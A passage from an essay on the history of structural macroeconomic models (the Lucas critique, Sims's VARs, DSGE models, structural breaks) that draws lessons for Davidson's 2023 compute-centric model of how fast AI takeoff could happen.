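A permanent credit lowers the cost by 2.9. It makes the machine cheaper to buy but also lowers its resale value next year, when new machines will still be cheap. An occasional credit lowers the cost by 13.1 when it comes on, because the value of a machine bought now is about to recover. In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment companies want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the occasional credit has 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method would give. In the extreme case, in which credits come and go every other year, the ratio is about 7.

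These ratios come from a model, not from data. The model assumes that companies adjust completely within a year, and Lucas thought that more realistic delays would lower the 4.5 somewhat. People's reactions defeat the policy in the inflation example, but here they make it several times stronger.

### Lucas and Sargent against Solow

Lucas and Sargent attacked the large models more broadly in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, presented at a June 1978 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference on why high inflation and high unemployment had persisted together. They called the models' predictions for the 1970s "wildly incorrect" and the models "of no value in guiding policy".

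Lucas and Sargent's main argument concerned the identification problem. Different structures can fit the data equally well, so a modeller needs outside assumptions to choose among them. The model builders had left most variables out of each equation, assumed that the disturbances were related over time only in simple ways, and classified some variables as exogenous. Lucas and Sargent found poor grounds for all of these assumptions. For example, nearly every model made expected inflation a weighted sum of past inflation rates. But inflation in the same models also depended on many other variables, so the modellers had in effect assumed that people ignored information that, according to the models, would have helped them predict it.

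Lucas and Sargent also objected that economists called money and taxes exogenous because a government could set them without looking at the economy. Estimation depends on whether governments had actually done so in the years that supplied the data. Christopher Sims had devised a test for this, and Lucas and Sargent complained that leading model builders denied it was useful. The same question applies to a takeoff model that treats spending on compute as exogenous, since companies decide how much to spend partly by looking at how AI is progressing.

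Robert Solow of MIT replied at the end of the conference in *Summary and Evaluation*. He read out a list of the critics' harshest phrases and said that the models deserved a B, or sometimes a B minus, and that nothing in their record "suggests suicide". He thought the models had a simpler fault, which was that their builders had studied spending in detail and neglected supply, so rises in food and oil prices took them by surprise. Klein had reported that, with no change to the parameters of the then-current Wharton model, an increase in government spending moved inflation and unemployment in opposite directions, while an increase in food or oil prices raised both.

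Solow admitted that this was only moderately good news, because an economist can nearly always repair a model after the event. He also granted part of the critique. He said that an apparent change in structure may be the economy "reacting to its own past", and that people who had lived through the 1970s might no longer be naive about inflation. He was more critical of the theory that Lucas and Sargent wanted to replace the old models with, in which people optimise and markets always clear. He argued that an economist learns little from knowing that people optimise unless she also knows what they want and what limits they think they face.

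Other Keynesians accepted the logic and asked for evidence. Franco Modigliani, quoted by Goutsmedt and colleagues, said his objection was "not one of principles, but of applications". The French economist Edmond Malinvaud thought that people notice a policy change only when it affects them directly. When Stanley Fischer wrote that the critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support, Lucas protested in a letter that there was a "mountain of evidence". Fischer replied that this evidence consisted of examples, not demonstrations.

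Fischer had a point, since showing that parameters can change does not show how much they did. But the Keynesians' demand for statistical proof that people had changed their behaviour was also flawed, because a government can get that proof only after trying the policy.

### Tests on American data

The Fed's change of policy in October 1979 was close to an experimental test of the Lucas critique. Its new chairman, Paul Volcker, tightened policy sharply to bring down inflation and began to target the money supply instead of interest rates. If Lucas was right, equations estimated before then should have stopped fitting the data. Olivier Blanchard took the DRI model's 1978 wage equation and re-estimated it several times, adding one year of data each time. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that its coefficients hardly changed, at least until 1982. In the Fed's own model, however, the equation linking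 long-term interest rates to short-term ones did shift. Bond traders lose money if they misjudge the central bank, so they would plausibly react sooner than people who negotiate wages. Blanchard warned that the stable wage equation could mean either that people had not changed how they formed expectations or that expectations had little influence on wages.

Cochrane (2014), in *Lucas and Sargent Revisited*, remembers the same period as a victory for Lucas, because inflation "dropped like a stone" in 1982, much faster than Keynesians had thought possible. He gives no forecast for comparison, but recalls a gloomy one by Paul Samuelson and asks his readers to find it. Blanchard's result is better evidence because he used a model from before the change, although the result covers only the first few years.

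Alan Blinder looked for breaks over a longer period, 1955 to 1987. He regressed inflation on its own past values and unemployment, and found no statistically significant change in the coefficients. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Fed economists Ericsson and Irons went through every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique empirically.

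Ericsson and Irons also tested the critique on the demand for money in Britain, using a test of super exogeneity. In this test, the economist finds a date when the behaviour of a policy variable clearly changed, then checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed at the same time. If it did not, the critique does not apply to that equation, at least for policy changes of that size. The British equation passed, and Ericsson and Irons cite many similar results.

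Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, gave a reason to doubt all these results. He simulated an economy in which people respond to policy, so the critique is true and quantitatively important, and applied the super exogeneity test to the data. In samples as small as those economists usually have, the test could not detect the problem. Many of the equations in Ericsson and Irons's collection could therefore have passed even if Lucas was right about them.

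In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (1999, revised version published in 2003), Estrella and Fuhrer compared two kinds of small model on American data from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking models, the kind Lucas criticised, explain inflation and output by their own past values and interest rates. Forward-looking models, the proposed remedy, explicitly include people's expectations for the next quarter. Economists derive their equations from the choices of optimising households and firms, so their parameters should stay the same when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer first estimated the Fed's policy rule on data up to late 1979. When they applied it to later years, its errors more than doubled, which suggests that policy had changed.

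They then tested whether each model's parameters differed before and after the known changes at the Fed. For the backward-looking model, if its parameters were stable, chance would have produced differences at least as large as those observed between 19 and 66 percent of the time, depending on the dates compared, so they could not reject stability. For the simplest forward-looking model, that probability was below one in ten million. A version that allowed for persistent disturbances did better but still failed every test at the 5 percent level. When they estimated the break date from the data, the backward-looking model also failed, with a break in 1983 and a probability of about 2 percent.

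This counts against forward-looking models as a remedy, but it is weaker evidence against Lucas's diagnosis, because a poor model of how people look ahead can be unstable even if people do look ahead. The simplest forward-looking model fitted badly even in the years used to estimate it, and its failure came entirely from shifts in the average levels of inflation and output.

### How large the effect has been

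Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (published in a journal in 2005), tried to measure the size of the effect. He used estimates for the United States to simulate economies in which people look ahead and understand policy perfectly. In each simulation the central bank followed one rule for 30 years and another for the next 30. He based one pair of rules on the economist John Taylor's estimates that the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each extra point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. Rudebusch scaled these up to 1.1 and 2.1 because 0.81 would have made the simulated economy unstable.

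He then estimated a backward-looking model on the simulated data and tested whether its parameters had changed at the midpoint. The test would indicate a break in 5 percent of samples even if nothing had changed. Across all pairs of rules and all economies with forward-looking people, it indicated a break in a median of 6 percent of samples and at most 15.8 percent. In economies about twice as sensitive to interest rates, which Rudebusch considered fairly extreme, the highest figure was 45 percent.

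The test misses most breaks partly because they are small. In a simplified version of the model, the coefficient linking this year's output gap (how far output is from its normal level) to last year's fell from 0.92 to 0.88 as the central bank's responses became stronger. It fell much further, from 0.65 to 0.37, when Rudebusch made people in the model look ahead more than he thought plausible. He set aside Lindé's more worrying results, arguing that Lindé's artificial economy did not behave enough like a real one.

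Rudebusch made the breaks easier to find by assuming that people recognised the new rule immediately and that the economist knew its date. But he deliberately left out changes in the constants of the equations, such as those that follow when a central bank lowers its inflation target. In the country with the disappearing trade-off, only the constant changed, from 7 to 9, and that made the economist's advice worthless. Rudebusch's results therefore support using old equations to work out how the economy responds to a moderately tougher or softer central bank, but they don't show that those equations will give the right level of unemployment after a lasting change in average inflation.

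Sims suggested in 1982 that many policy changes might have little effect on how people behave, because people know that governments change course and the new policy falls within the range they already had in mind. He later complained, in *Monetary Policy Models*, that many economists had taken the critique to mean that they had nothing useful to tell a central bank about its monthly decisions and should study only the choice between permanent rules.

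The Fed's policy changes between the 1960s and the 1990s seem to have had a modest effect on equations for output and inflation, and a clearer effect on those for interest rates. Changes that people know to be temporary, such as Lucas's tax credit, could in theory make the usual estimates wrong by a factor of several. No one has measured the effect of policies outside past experience, and Rudebusch warns, as do Estrella and Fuhrer, that past stability does not guarantee stability under such policies.

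A first cap on the compute that AI companies may use for research would be a policy of that last kind. The American investment tax credit of 1962 was another, and Lucas thought that its novelty might make it impossible to work out how long companies had expected it to last. He was more hopeful about rules that a government announces and keeps to. To forecast the effects of a cap, a modeller would need to know whether companies expect it to last for one year or for twenty, because a company that expects it to end soon may wait instead of changing its methods.

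## Parameter instability and what became of the models after 1976

Lucas was concerned with parameters that change because policy has changed, but parameters can also change when policy stays the same. Suppose banks in the small two-equation economy start issuing credit cards, and households now spend 130 plus three quarters of their income, up from 100 plus the same share. With investment at 200, income rises to 1,320. The economist's model still gives 1,200, so her forecast will be 120 too low every year until she re-estimates the equation. Her policy advice remains sound, though, because the multiplier is still 4 and an extra 50 of investment still adds 200 to income.

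Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, attribute such breaks to inventions, new laws and political turmoil as well as to shifts in economic policy. They add that forecasters usually have only a vague idea of what is changing and, even when they see a change coming, struggle to quantify its effect.

### How common the breaks are

*Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (Stock and Watson 1994; revised journal version 1996) examined 76 monthly series for the American economy from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. Stock and Watson used each series to help forecast each of the others, 5,700 pairs in all, and tested whether the coefficients of each forecasting equation had stayed the same. A test designed to detect coefficients that drift a little every month rejected stability in more than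 70 percent of the pairs. If every equation had been stable, it would have rejected stability in about 10 percent.

They also tested for sudden breaks. This test compares the coefficients before and after each date in the middle 70 percent of the sample, then uses the date at which they differ most. Trying so many dates makes it easier to find a large difference by chance, so the test requires a higher threshold. For a single coefficient, *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle* (Stock 2004) gives a threshold of 2.95 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. Even with the higher threshold, about 60 percent of the pairs failed this test of stability.

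One response to unstable coefficients is a forecasting method that lets them change. Stock and Watson tried several, estimating each on data up to 1978 and then forecasting one month ahead until 1993. In 57 percent of the pairs of variables, the best of sixteen methods either kept the coefficients fixed or re-estimated them each month on all the data so far. Two-variable equations with drifting coefficients came first in only 10 percent, usually by a small margin. Equations with fixed coefficients occasionally failed badly, so re-estimating them was worthwhile. The more elaborate methods added little, perhaps because an economist can know that a relation is unstable without knowing which way it will move next.

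The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates shows how quickly a good predictor can turn into a bad one. Stock compares forecasts of American growth that used this gap with forecasts from an autoregression, which uses only past growth. From 1971 to 1984, adding the gap cut the mean squared error by about half. From 1985 to 1999, it made the error two and a half times as large. Adding house prices slightly increased the error in the earlier period and slightly reduced it in the later one. Stock reports that switching to whichever predictor has done best in the last two years works poorly, because it often selects a predictor that was merely lucky. Averaging many forecasts works better, since the predictors tend to fail at different times.

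These tests do not show how many of the breaks came from policy. The estimated dates cluster around 1974–75, just after the oil crisis, and 1980–81, just after the Fed changed its methods. Better evidence comes from a later drop in the volatility of American growth. The standard deviation of annual growth fell from about 2.7 percentage points in the 1970s and 1980s to 1.5 between 1990 and 2001. To test whether the Fed caused the drop, Stock and Watson put its old and new policy rules into four models. The new rule accounted for at most 26 percent of the drop, and in one model it made growth slightly more volatile. If the models are roughly right, most of the drop came from changes in the private economy or from smaller shocks.

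### When average growth falls

Suppose a country's economy has grown by 3 percent a year for decades, and growth then falls permanently to 1.5 percent. This is a location shift, a structural break in the average level or growth rate of a series. An economist who uses a model with the old average built in keeps forecasting 3 percent and is wrong by 1.5 points every year. Someone who knows no economics and always forecasts last year's growth rate is wrong by 1.5 points in the first year and right from then on.

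The economist's forecasts would be 1.5 points too high every year even if her model correctly described everything that makes growth vary around its average. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) prove this in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* for a forecaster who has discovered the exact process that generated the past data. If the average shifts, her errors keep the same sign until she changes her estimate of it.

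The neighbour's method has a drawback when growth also varies randomly, because he treats every random movement as permanent. If growth falls to 1.5 percent for only one year, the economist is wrong once, but the neighbour is wrong twice because he expects the bad year to repeat. Suppose the random part of growth is typically 1 percentage point and is independent from year to year. Before the shift, the typical error is 1 point for the economist and 1.4 for the neighbour. After the shift, the economist's error rises to 1.8 while the neighbour's stays at 1.4.

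If the random part is typically 2 points, however, her error after the shift is 2.5 and his is 2.8, so she still does better with the wrong average. The neighbour's forecasts are better only when the shift is larger than the typical random movement. A fall of 1.5 points would have been too small to justify his method in the United States of the 1960s or 1970s. An average of the last five years is a good compromise, with a typical error of 2.2 once five years have passed since the shift.

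Add factors work for the same reason. If the economist adds last year's error to this year's forecast, she gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is correct. In this simple case, her forecast matches the neighbour's, but with a fuller model she also keeps whatever the model explains about the causes of growth. Castle and colleagues show that, in general, adding the latest error gives the same forecast as rewriting the model in terms of changes, which removes the old average. The forecasters of the 1960s were therefore doing something sensible, even if they could not have justified it this way.

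Clements and Hendry argue that location shifts are the main cause of serious forecast failures, and that other changes in parameters matter much less. Consider two rules for growth:

growth = 1.5 + 0.5 × last year's growth

growth = 2.7 + 0.1 × last year's growth

Both numbers differ greatly between the rules, but average growth is 3 percent under each. An economist who keeps using the old rule after the economy switches to the new one will make somewhat larger errors, but not all in the same direction. In a simulation with two variables, Clements and Hendry changed every constant and feedback coefficient enormously while keeping the averages fixed, and the series looked almost the same as before. When they moved the averages by only three times the size of a typical disturbance, the break was obvious.

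From results like these, Rossi (2021) concludes in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that a break in a model's parameters need not spoil its forecasts, and that forecasts can deteriorate without one, for example because the disturbances have grown. She therefore advises checking, period by period, whether a model's forecasts have become worse, instead of testing its parameters for breaks.

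British data from the 1980s contain a real location shift. Economists' equation for how much money people held in cash and current accounts had been stable for almost a decade. In 1984, after a change in the law, banks began to pay interest on current accounts, so people moved money into them. Over the following years, inflation-adjusted money holdings rose at the fastest rate on record, while the model forecast a fall. The same model rewritten in terms of changes made no such systematic error. The modellers had left out the interest rate on current accounts, and no test on the earlier data could have revealed the omission because that rate had always been zero.

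Takeoff modellers have a similar problem. Their models do include AI's contribution to AI research, but that contribution was close to zero in most of the years in their data, so the data from those years contain little information about its effect.

The evidence that location shifts cause most large failures consists of theory, simulations and cases like this one. Nobody has counted all the failures and sorted them by cause. Stock and Watson's results also seem to weaken the case. The tests in their study that best detect shifts in an average rarely found any, and they concluded that such shifts were not a major feature of their data. But they had converted most of their series to monthly changes or growth rates, which turns a lasting jump in level into a single odd month. Their tests could still have found a lasting change in a growth rate, and Stock reports no detectable break in the growth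 of American GDP between 1959 and 2002. The case for location shifts is therefore stronger for prices, interest rates and money than for growth.

Forecasts can miss in the same direction for years. Rossi shows that the Fed's staff and a panel of professional forecasters both predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and then too much for two decades after 1980. These forecasts included a good deal of judgment, so judgment does not reliably correct for a shift either.

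The length of tasks that AI systems can complete may also have undergone a location shift. It grew an average of 3.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, but has grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023. A forecaster who kept the longer average would underestimate task length by nearly half after one year and by almost three quarters after two. A forecaster who always projected the latest pace would adjust quickly, but would also mistake a temporary burst for a lasting change.

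### Sims's objection and vector autoregressions

*Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims, 1980) attacked the assumptions that allowed economists to estimate the large models. The market for grain shows why they needed such assumptions. Past prices and quantities reflect supply and demand together, so an economist who plots one against the other cannot tell how either farmers or consumers respond to price. But if bad weather reduces the harvest and doesn't affect how much grain consumers want at a given price, the changes it causes in price and quantity trace out demand. The economist has to assume that weather does not belong in the demand equation, which is an example of what economists call an identifying restriction.

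Sims accepted this restriction as reasonable, but he objected that a large model needed far more restrictions than there were good reasons for, and called the result "incredible". The builders had written their equations one at a time and put a few plausible variables into each. But the same households decide how much to spend, work and keep in the bank, so a variable that affects one decision should in principle affect all of them. Leaving it out of most of the equations may do little harm to each one but still badly distort the system as a whole.

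He also looked at how the builders had chosen their exogenous variables. One version of the Fed's model had more than 90. The builders treated some, such as farm prices and exports, as exogenous only because explaining them would have taken too much work. They treated others, such as government spending and the Fed's discount rate, as exogenous because officials set them, even though officials plainly respond to the economy.

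Expectations weaken even the good restrictions. A frost in Brazil has no effect on how much Americans like coffee, but Americans who read about it may stock up before the price rises. The frost then affects demand as well as supply, so it can't cleanly separate the two. Lucas and Sargent had made a similar complaint two years before Sims, who acknowledged that the basic criticism was old and credited an article by T. C. Liu.

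The builders needed restrictions like these because they had too little data. In his Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, Sims (2011) recalls that the first volume on the Brookings model described about 150 estimated equations, and that about 44 quarters of data were available. If each equation had included a constant and the last four values of 150 variables, it would have had 601 coefficients. Nobody can estimate 601 coefficients from 44 observations, so the builders had to set most of them to zero in advance.

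Sims proposed using fewer variables and dropping the restrictions. In a vector autoregression, or VAR, the economist chooses a handful of variables and forecasts each one from the past values of all of them. In a VAR with output, inflation and an interest rate, for example, inflation depends on past inflation, output and interest rates. The economist doesn't have to decide which variables are exogenous, and policy has its own equation. Sims estimated a system of six variables. With four past quarters of each variable, such a system has 25 coefficients per equation.

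Even 25 is a lot for a short sample, and unrestricted VARs often forecast poorly. Forecasters therefore pull the coefficients partway towards a simple rule, usually that each variable will stay where it is. Diebold describes the resulting forecasts as drastically better. Pulling the coefficients this way is also a restriction, but a mild one that strong evidence in the data can override.

Christiano (2012) lists three uses that Sims proposed for VARs: forecasting, designing and evaluating economic models, and evaluating policies. VARs are best suited to forecasting. A VAR is a reduced-form relation, so it can show that output usually falls after interest rates rise without showing that the rise caused the fall. The central bank may have raised rates because it saw a boom about to end. To distinguish between these explanations, an economist has to add an identifying restriction, such as the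 assumption that a change in interest rates has no effect on output within the same month. This approach needs far fewer restrictions than the large models did, and the economist can state them openly.

VARs are also vulnerable to breaks. Castle and colleagues compared methods of forecasting British growth during the recession that began in 2008, and British unemployment over roughly the same years. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for forecasts of annual growth one quarter ahead and unemployment one year ahead.

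| Method | Growth, 2008–2011 | Unemployment, 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Same VAR with its latest error added | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Last observed value | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Average growth had dropped suddenly, and using the last observed value as the forecast predicted growth better than the VAR did. The corrected VAR did better than both, so the VAR's estimates of how the variables affect one another were evidently useful once the correction had compensated for the shift. Unemployment had no such shift, and the correction made its forecasts worse.

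The unemployment figures also show why a model needs the right causal variable. Output fell by about 6 percent in 2008–09, which on past experience should have caused a steep rise in unemployment, but the rate rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. A short-sample model that forecast unemployment from growth did badly. One that used the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate did much better, because the Bank of England had cut interest rates sharply. A crude forecast can beat a causal model after a break, but this causal model included the variable that had changed.

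### Models of optimising households and firms

Academic economists who accepted Lucas's argument developed dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, whose parameters were meant to stay the same when policy changed. "Dynamic" means that decisions today depend on the future as well as the past, "stochastic" means that random shocks hit the economy, and "general equilibrium" means that prices and everyone's decisions are worked out together. The large models had assumed a rule for household spending, such as three quarters of income, whereas a DSGE modeller derives the rule from what households want and what they can afford.

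In a simple case, a household that plans ahead will choose

growth of its spending = 0.5 × (interest rate after tax − 2)

Suppose a household's spending grows each year by 0.5 × (after-tax interest rate − 2) percent. The 2 measures its impatience, and the 0.5 measures how readily it postpones spending when saving pays well. If the interest rate is 4 percent and there is no tax, its spending grows by 1 percent a year. An economist who knew only the past data would find the line growth = 0.5 × interest rate − 1, which fits those data just as well as the household's actual rule. Then the government takes half of all interest in tax. The household now earns 2 percent and its spending stops growing, but the economist's line still gives 1 percent. A DSGE modeller who uses the household's rule correctly predicts zero growth, because the tax has changed neither its impatience nor its willingness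 to wait.

This improves conditional forecasts if the modeller has described the household correctly. She can also handle announcements and temporary measures, which the old consumption equations treated like any other change in income. But the parameters are stable only to the extent that the theory is true, and the forward-looking equations that Estrella and Fuhrer tested were less stable than the backward-looking ones.

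Modellers also had to find values for these parameters. In 1982, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott introduced an approach called calibration, in which modellers often chose values that seemed reasonable or that earlier studies had suggested, then checked whether the simulated economy resembled the real one. Diebold thought this was adequate for exploring a theory but not for forecasting. In his example, a modeller assumes that 95 percent of a technology shock carries over from one period to the next, when 73 percent would give the best forecasts. Both figures might look reasonable, but after four periods 81 percent of the shock remains under the first and 28 percent under the second. Calibration also gives no measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

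Takeoff modellers who choose a value for the elasticity of substitution, or for how quickly ideas get harder to find, are calibrating in this sense. Sims's Nobel lecture shows what a single best estimate can hide. He fitted a small Keynesian model to American data from 1929 to 1940. The best estimate of how strongly investment responds to growing consumption was zero, which implied a multiplier of 2.3. But any response up to about 0.25 was also quite plausible, and most of the plausible multiplier values were well above 2.3. Reporting the whole range, as Sims recommended, would have given a government quite different advice.

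Central banks had only just begun to use DSGE models seriously for forecasting when the financial crisis came. The Cleveland Fed's *Macroeconomic Models, Forecasting, and Policymaking* (2011) acknowledges that most models of every kind failed to predict it, and suggests that this was partly because they did not fully include the growing role of finance or the links between countries. Rossi finds that the Fed's staff and the professional forecasters were both roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, but then greatly underestimated how far output would fall. The professional forecasters did somewhat worse.

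Forecasters who did not rely on DSGE models missed the crisis too, so it would be unfair to blame this failure on those models in particular. But it does show the limits of Lucas's remedy, because a model can describe the decisions of households and firms in perfect detail and still leave out the banks. Studies that Rossi cites found that some indicators would have helped to predict the recession, but not the ones that had worked in normal times. Clements and Hendry had also pointed out, just before the worst of the crisis, that DSGE models and VARs pull their forecasts back towards old averages, as the large models did.

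The Cleveland Fed's economists defended DSGE models as a way to compare policies and as a common language for academics and central bankers. They thought the models should not be judged on their failure to forecast the crisis. That is a fair defence of a model used only for conditional forecasts, but it is less convincing because the financial system also influenced the effects of policy.

### The large models that stayed in use

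Central banks never gave up large models. According to the Cleveland Fed, academics were developing models that addressed the Lucas critique, but the people who had to advise on interest rates had no alternative to the existing models, so they kept them and tried to improve them. Ray Fair and John Taylor worked out how to put forward-looking expectations into large systems of equations, and the Fed adopted models of this type.

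The Fed's main model of the American economy since 1996, FRB/US, is a direct successor to the Fed-MIT-Penn model. By 2011 it had more than 250 behavioural equations, roughly four times as many as the version of the earlier model that the Fed began using in 1970. Users can assume either that people's expectations match the model's own forecasts or that people forecast by simpler methods. So the Fed accepted part of Lucas's criticism but not his conclusion that economists should start again.

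In April 2014 the Fed published the model's equations, data and simulation programs. Boumans and Duarte recount that many economists were surprised that such a model still existed, although Fed staff had described it in print in 1997. The history these economists had learned ended with the Lucas critique and the move to DSGE models. Boumans and Duarte consider that history badly incomplete, because most of the later work took place in central banks, governments and consulting firms. They are equally critical of the history by Klein and his co-editors, in which the large models made steady progress and the critique hardly mattered.

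Commercial forecasting also did well. McGraw-Hill bought DRI in 1979, three years after Lucas's paper and a year after he and Sargent called such models useless for policy. The critique mattered little to customers who were mainly paying for an expert's judgment about the next year.

### Why the models lost their standing

Diebold attributes the decline mostly to theory, arguing that structural forecasting rises and falls with the economic theory behind it, usually after a delay. Economists became dissatisfied with Keynesian theory in the late 1960s because it did not explain why wages and prices were slow to adjust, and because it treated expectations crudely. High inflation and unemployment then deepened their dissatisfaction. The timing supports his account, since Friedman and Phelps had published their objections before the forecasts failed, and Hall was complaining about nonsensical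 results in 1971.

Forecast failure cannot fully explain why academics abandoned the large models. If it did, the people who paid for forecasts should have been the first to leave, but they were among those who stayed. DSGE models also largely kept their academic position after failing conspicuously in 2008, at least in the years just afterwards. The failures of the 1970s were probably so damaging because Friedman and Phelps had predicted them. The oil price may have caused much of what happened, as Solow argued, but he offered this explanation after the event.

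Sims's argument about identification is in some ways the most damaging, because it applies even when policy and the structure of the economy stay the same. But it came too late to explain the decline. Academics were already leaving large-scale modeling when he published it in 1980, and Liu's earlier version had not stopped anyone from building large models in the 1960s. Sims granted that the models did useful work in forecasting and policy analysis "despite their incredible identification". He contributed to the decline by offering an alternative, the VAR. A single researcher could estimate one with six variables and publish the result.

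Academic incentives could explain why universities and central banks diverged so sharply over the large models, though the evidence is only circumstantial. A graduate student who worked on a large model contributed one block to a team's unfinished project, whereas a small theoretical model or a VAR was a complete piece of work with one or two names on it. Sims observed in 1980 that researchers rarely planned their empirical work around the large models, and that scepticism was deepest among economists who neither built nor used them. But a simpler explanation could also account for the divergence, which is that universities and central banks had different jobs to do.

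The most likely explanation is that theorists lost confidence in the models first, and that the inflation of the 1970s then convinced most other academics. Academics could work on VARs and DSGE models instead. Central banks had heard the same arguments and seen the same forecasts fail, but they had to decide at the next meeting and had no better model.

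## The compute-centric takeoff model of 2023

Central banks could check their models against decades of national accounts. There are no comparable statistics on AI takeoff, so some of the first modellers based their models on how much computation companies use to train AI systems.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Her median estimate was about 10^35 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as additions. She based it on biological brains and trends in machine learning, and assumed that algorithms stayed as they were in 2020. She then projected how fast spending would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve, to estimate the year when a training run would be large enough.

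Tom Davidson extended her method in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He added a second, lower threshold and asked how long AI would take to get from it to the upper one. At the lower threshold AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and at the upper one it can readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year, and if there are enough chips to replace every human who does the task. Davidson chose 20 percent because 5 percent could come from a single success such as self-driving cars, while at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

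### Distance and speed

The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of the three quantities, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. The length of takeoff is roughly how much effective compute has to grow between the two thresholds, divided by that growth rate.

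Davidson put the upper threshold at 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's figure, because automating every task is harder than transforming the economy. The largest known run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24, so effective compute still had to grow by a factor of about 300 billion to reach the threshold.

Davidson guessed that the lower threshold was 10,000 times below the upper one, and considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) draws on several clues. Among humans, a brain 10 percent larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is 24 of these steps, or about 110 points, which Davidson thought would take someone from under 20 percent of tasks to nearly all of them. If an AI model ten times as large needs a hundred times the training compute, this comparison puts the thresholds only a factor of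 100 apart. But AI is much better at some tasks than others, so the first and last tasks it masters could be further apart than the brain comparison suggests. Extrapolations of language models' test scores put the easiest and hardest tests a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 apart. Davidson gave each clue a weight from 1 to 5 and used the weighted average as one guide to his final number.

The speed depends mostly on spending. Davidson expected spending to accelerate once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which in the model happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, or 3 percent according to a footnote in the same summary. From then on, the world's chip production grows by 22 percent a year, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run grows by about 72 percent a year until it reaches a ceiling. Spending on chip research grows by 17 percent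 a year, and spending on software research by 25 percent. These are continuous growth rates, so chip production doubles in about three years.

A semi-endogenous growth model turns research spending into progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so if cumulative spending grows by 25 percent a year, efficiency grows by 31 percent. For chips, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of operations per dollar, but chips still improve slowly at first because a sharp rise in one year's budget adds little to the total that companies have spent over decades.

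Suppose effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold. Putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run provides a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 1,000 takes about eight years, because software, chips and spending together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

### Automation feeding back into research

The eight-year figure assumes that nobody uses AI to do research. To include that, Davidson let AI take over research tasks gradually. In the simplest version, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks,

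research effort = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. The growth rate of research effort is then (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times that of C. If L grows by 25 percent a year and C by 100 percent, humans and AI contribute equally when f is 0.2, and AI contributes more after that. Davidson put the crossover at about a quarter of tasks, or somewhat more once he allowed for bottlenecks.

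The full model combines inputs with the same kind of function that Whitfill and Wu later used for labour and compute. Davidson's best guess is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, so the tasks AI can't do limit total output. If AI has automated half of all tasks, output at least doubles, because humans can concentrate on the other half, but it rises at most eightfold, however many AI systems are running. With 20 percent of tasks automated, output is multiplied by between 1.25 and just under 2. The amount of machinery available limits output further. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of chip research about a hundredfold.

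In simulations, automation made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, and a simple calculation in the summary gives the same number. At a constant speed of 1, the last 80 percent of the journey takes 0.8 units of time. If the speed instead rises as 1/x, where x is the fraction of the journey remaining, it takes 0.8² ÷ 2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast.

With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does no research and about 5 if it does. He then ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, discarding combinations in which AI could already have automated more than 1 percent of the economy. Half of the takeoffs lasted less than 2.9 years, one in ten less than 0.8 years, and one in ten more than 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave for the same range of compute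 requirements. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31, the median date became 2033 and the median takeoff 1.7 years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this result to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. The model has no sudden jumps, but AI goes from doing a fifth of human cognitive work to doing all of it in about three years.

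Davidson used his judgment to widen the range of simulated results for his own forecast, because the model leaves out both sudden jumps in capability and delays in putting AI to use. His final median was still 3 years, but he gave a 10 percent chance to less than 0.3 years and another 10 percent to more than 20. Forecasters in the 1960s made the same kind of correction, called an add factor. Davidson published the figures before and after the correction, so readers can see how much of the forecast is judgment.

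### Technical relations and behavioural ones

Lucas's argument applies to parameters that describe people's decisions, and much less to parameters that describe how machines work. Davidson does not sort his assumptions this way, but they are easy to sort.

| Relation | Type | Central value | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute to share of tasks AI can do | Technical | 20% at 10^32 operations, 100% at 10^36 | New kinds of algorithm, lack of data, rules on using AI |
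| Share of tasks automated to output | Technical | Half automated: 2 to 8 times the output | How fast workers move to the remaining tasks |
| Chip research to operations per dollar | Research return | 5.2 doublings per doubling of total spending | Physical limits |
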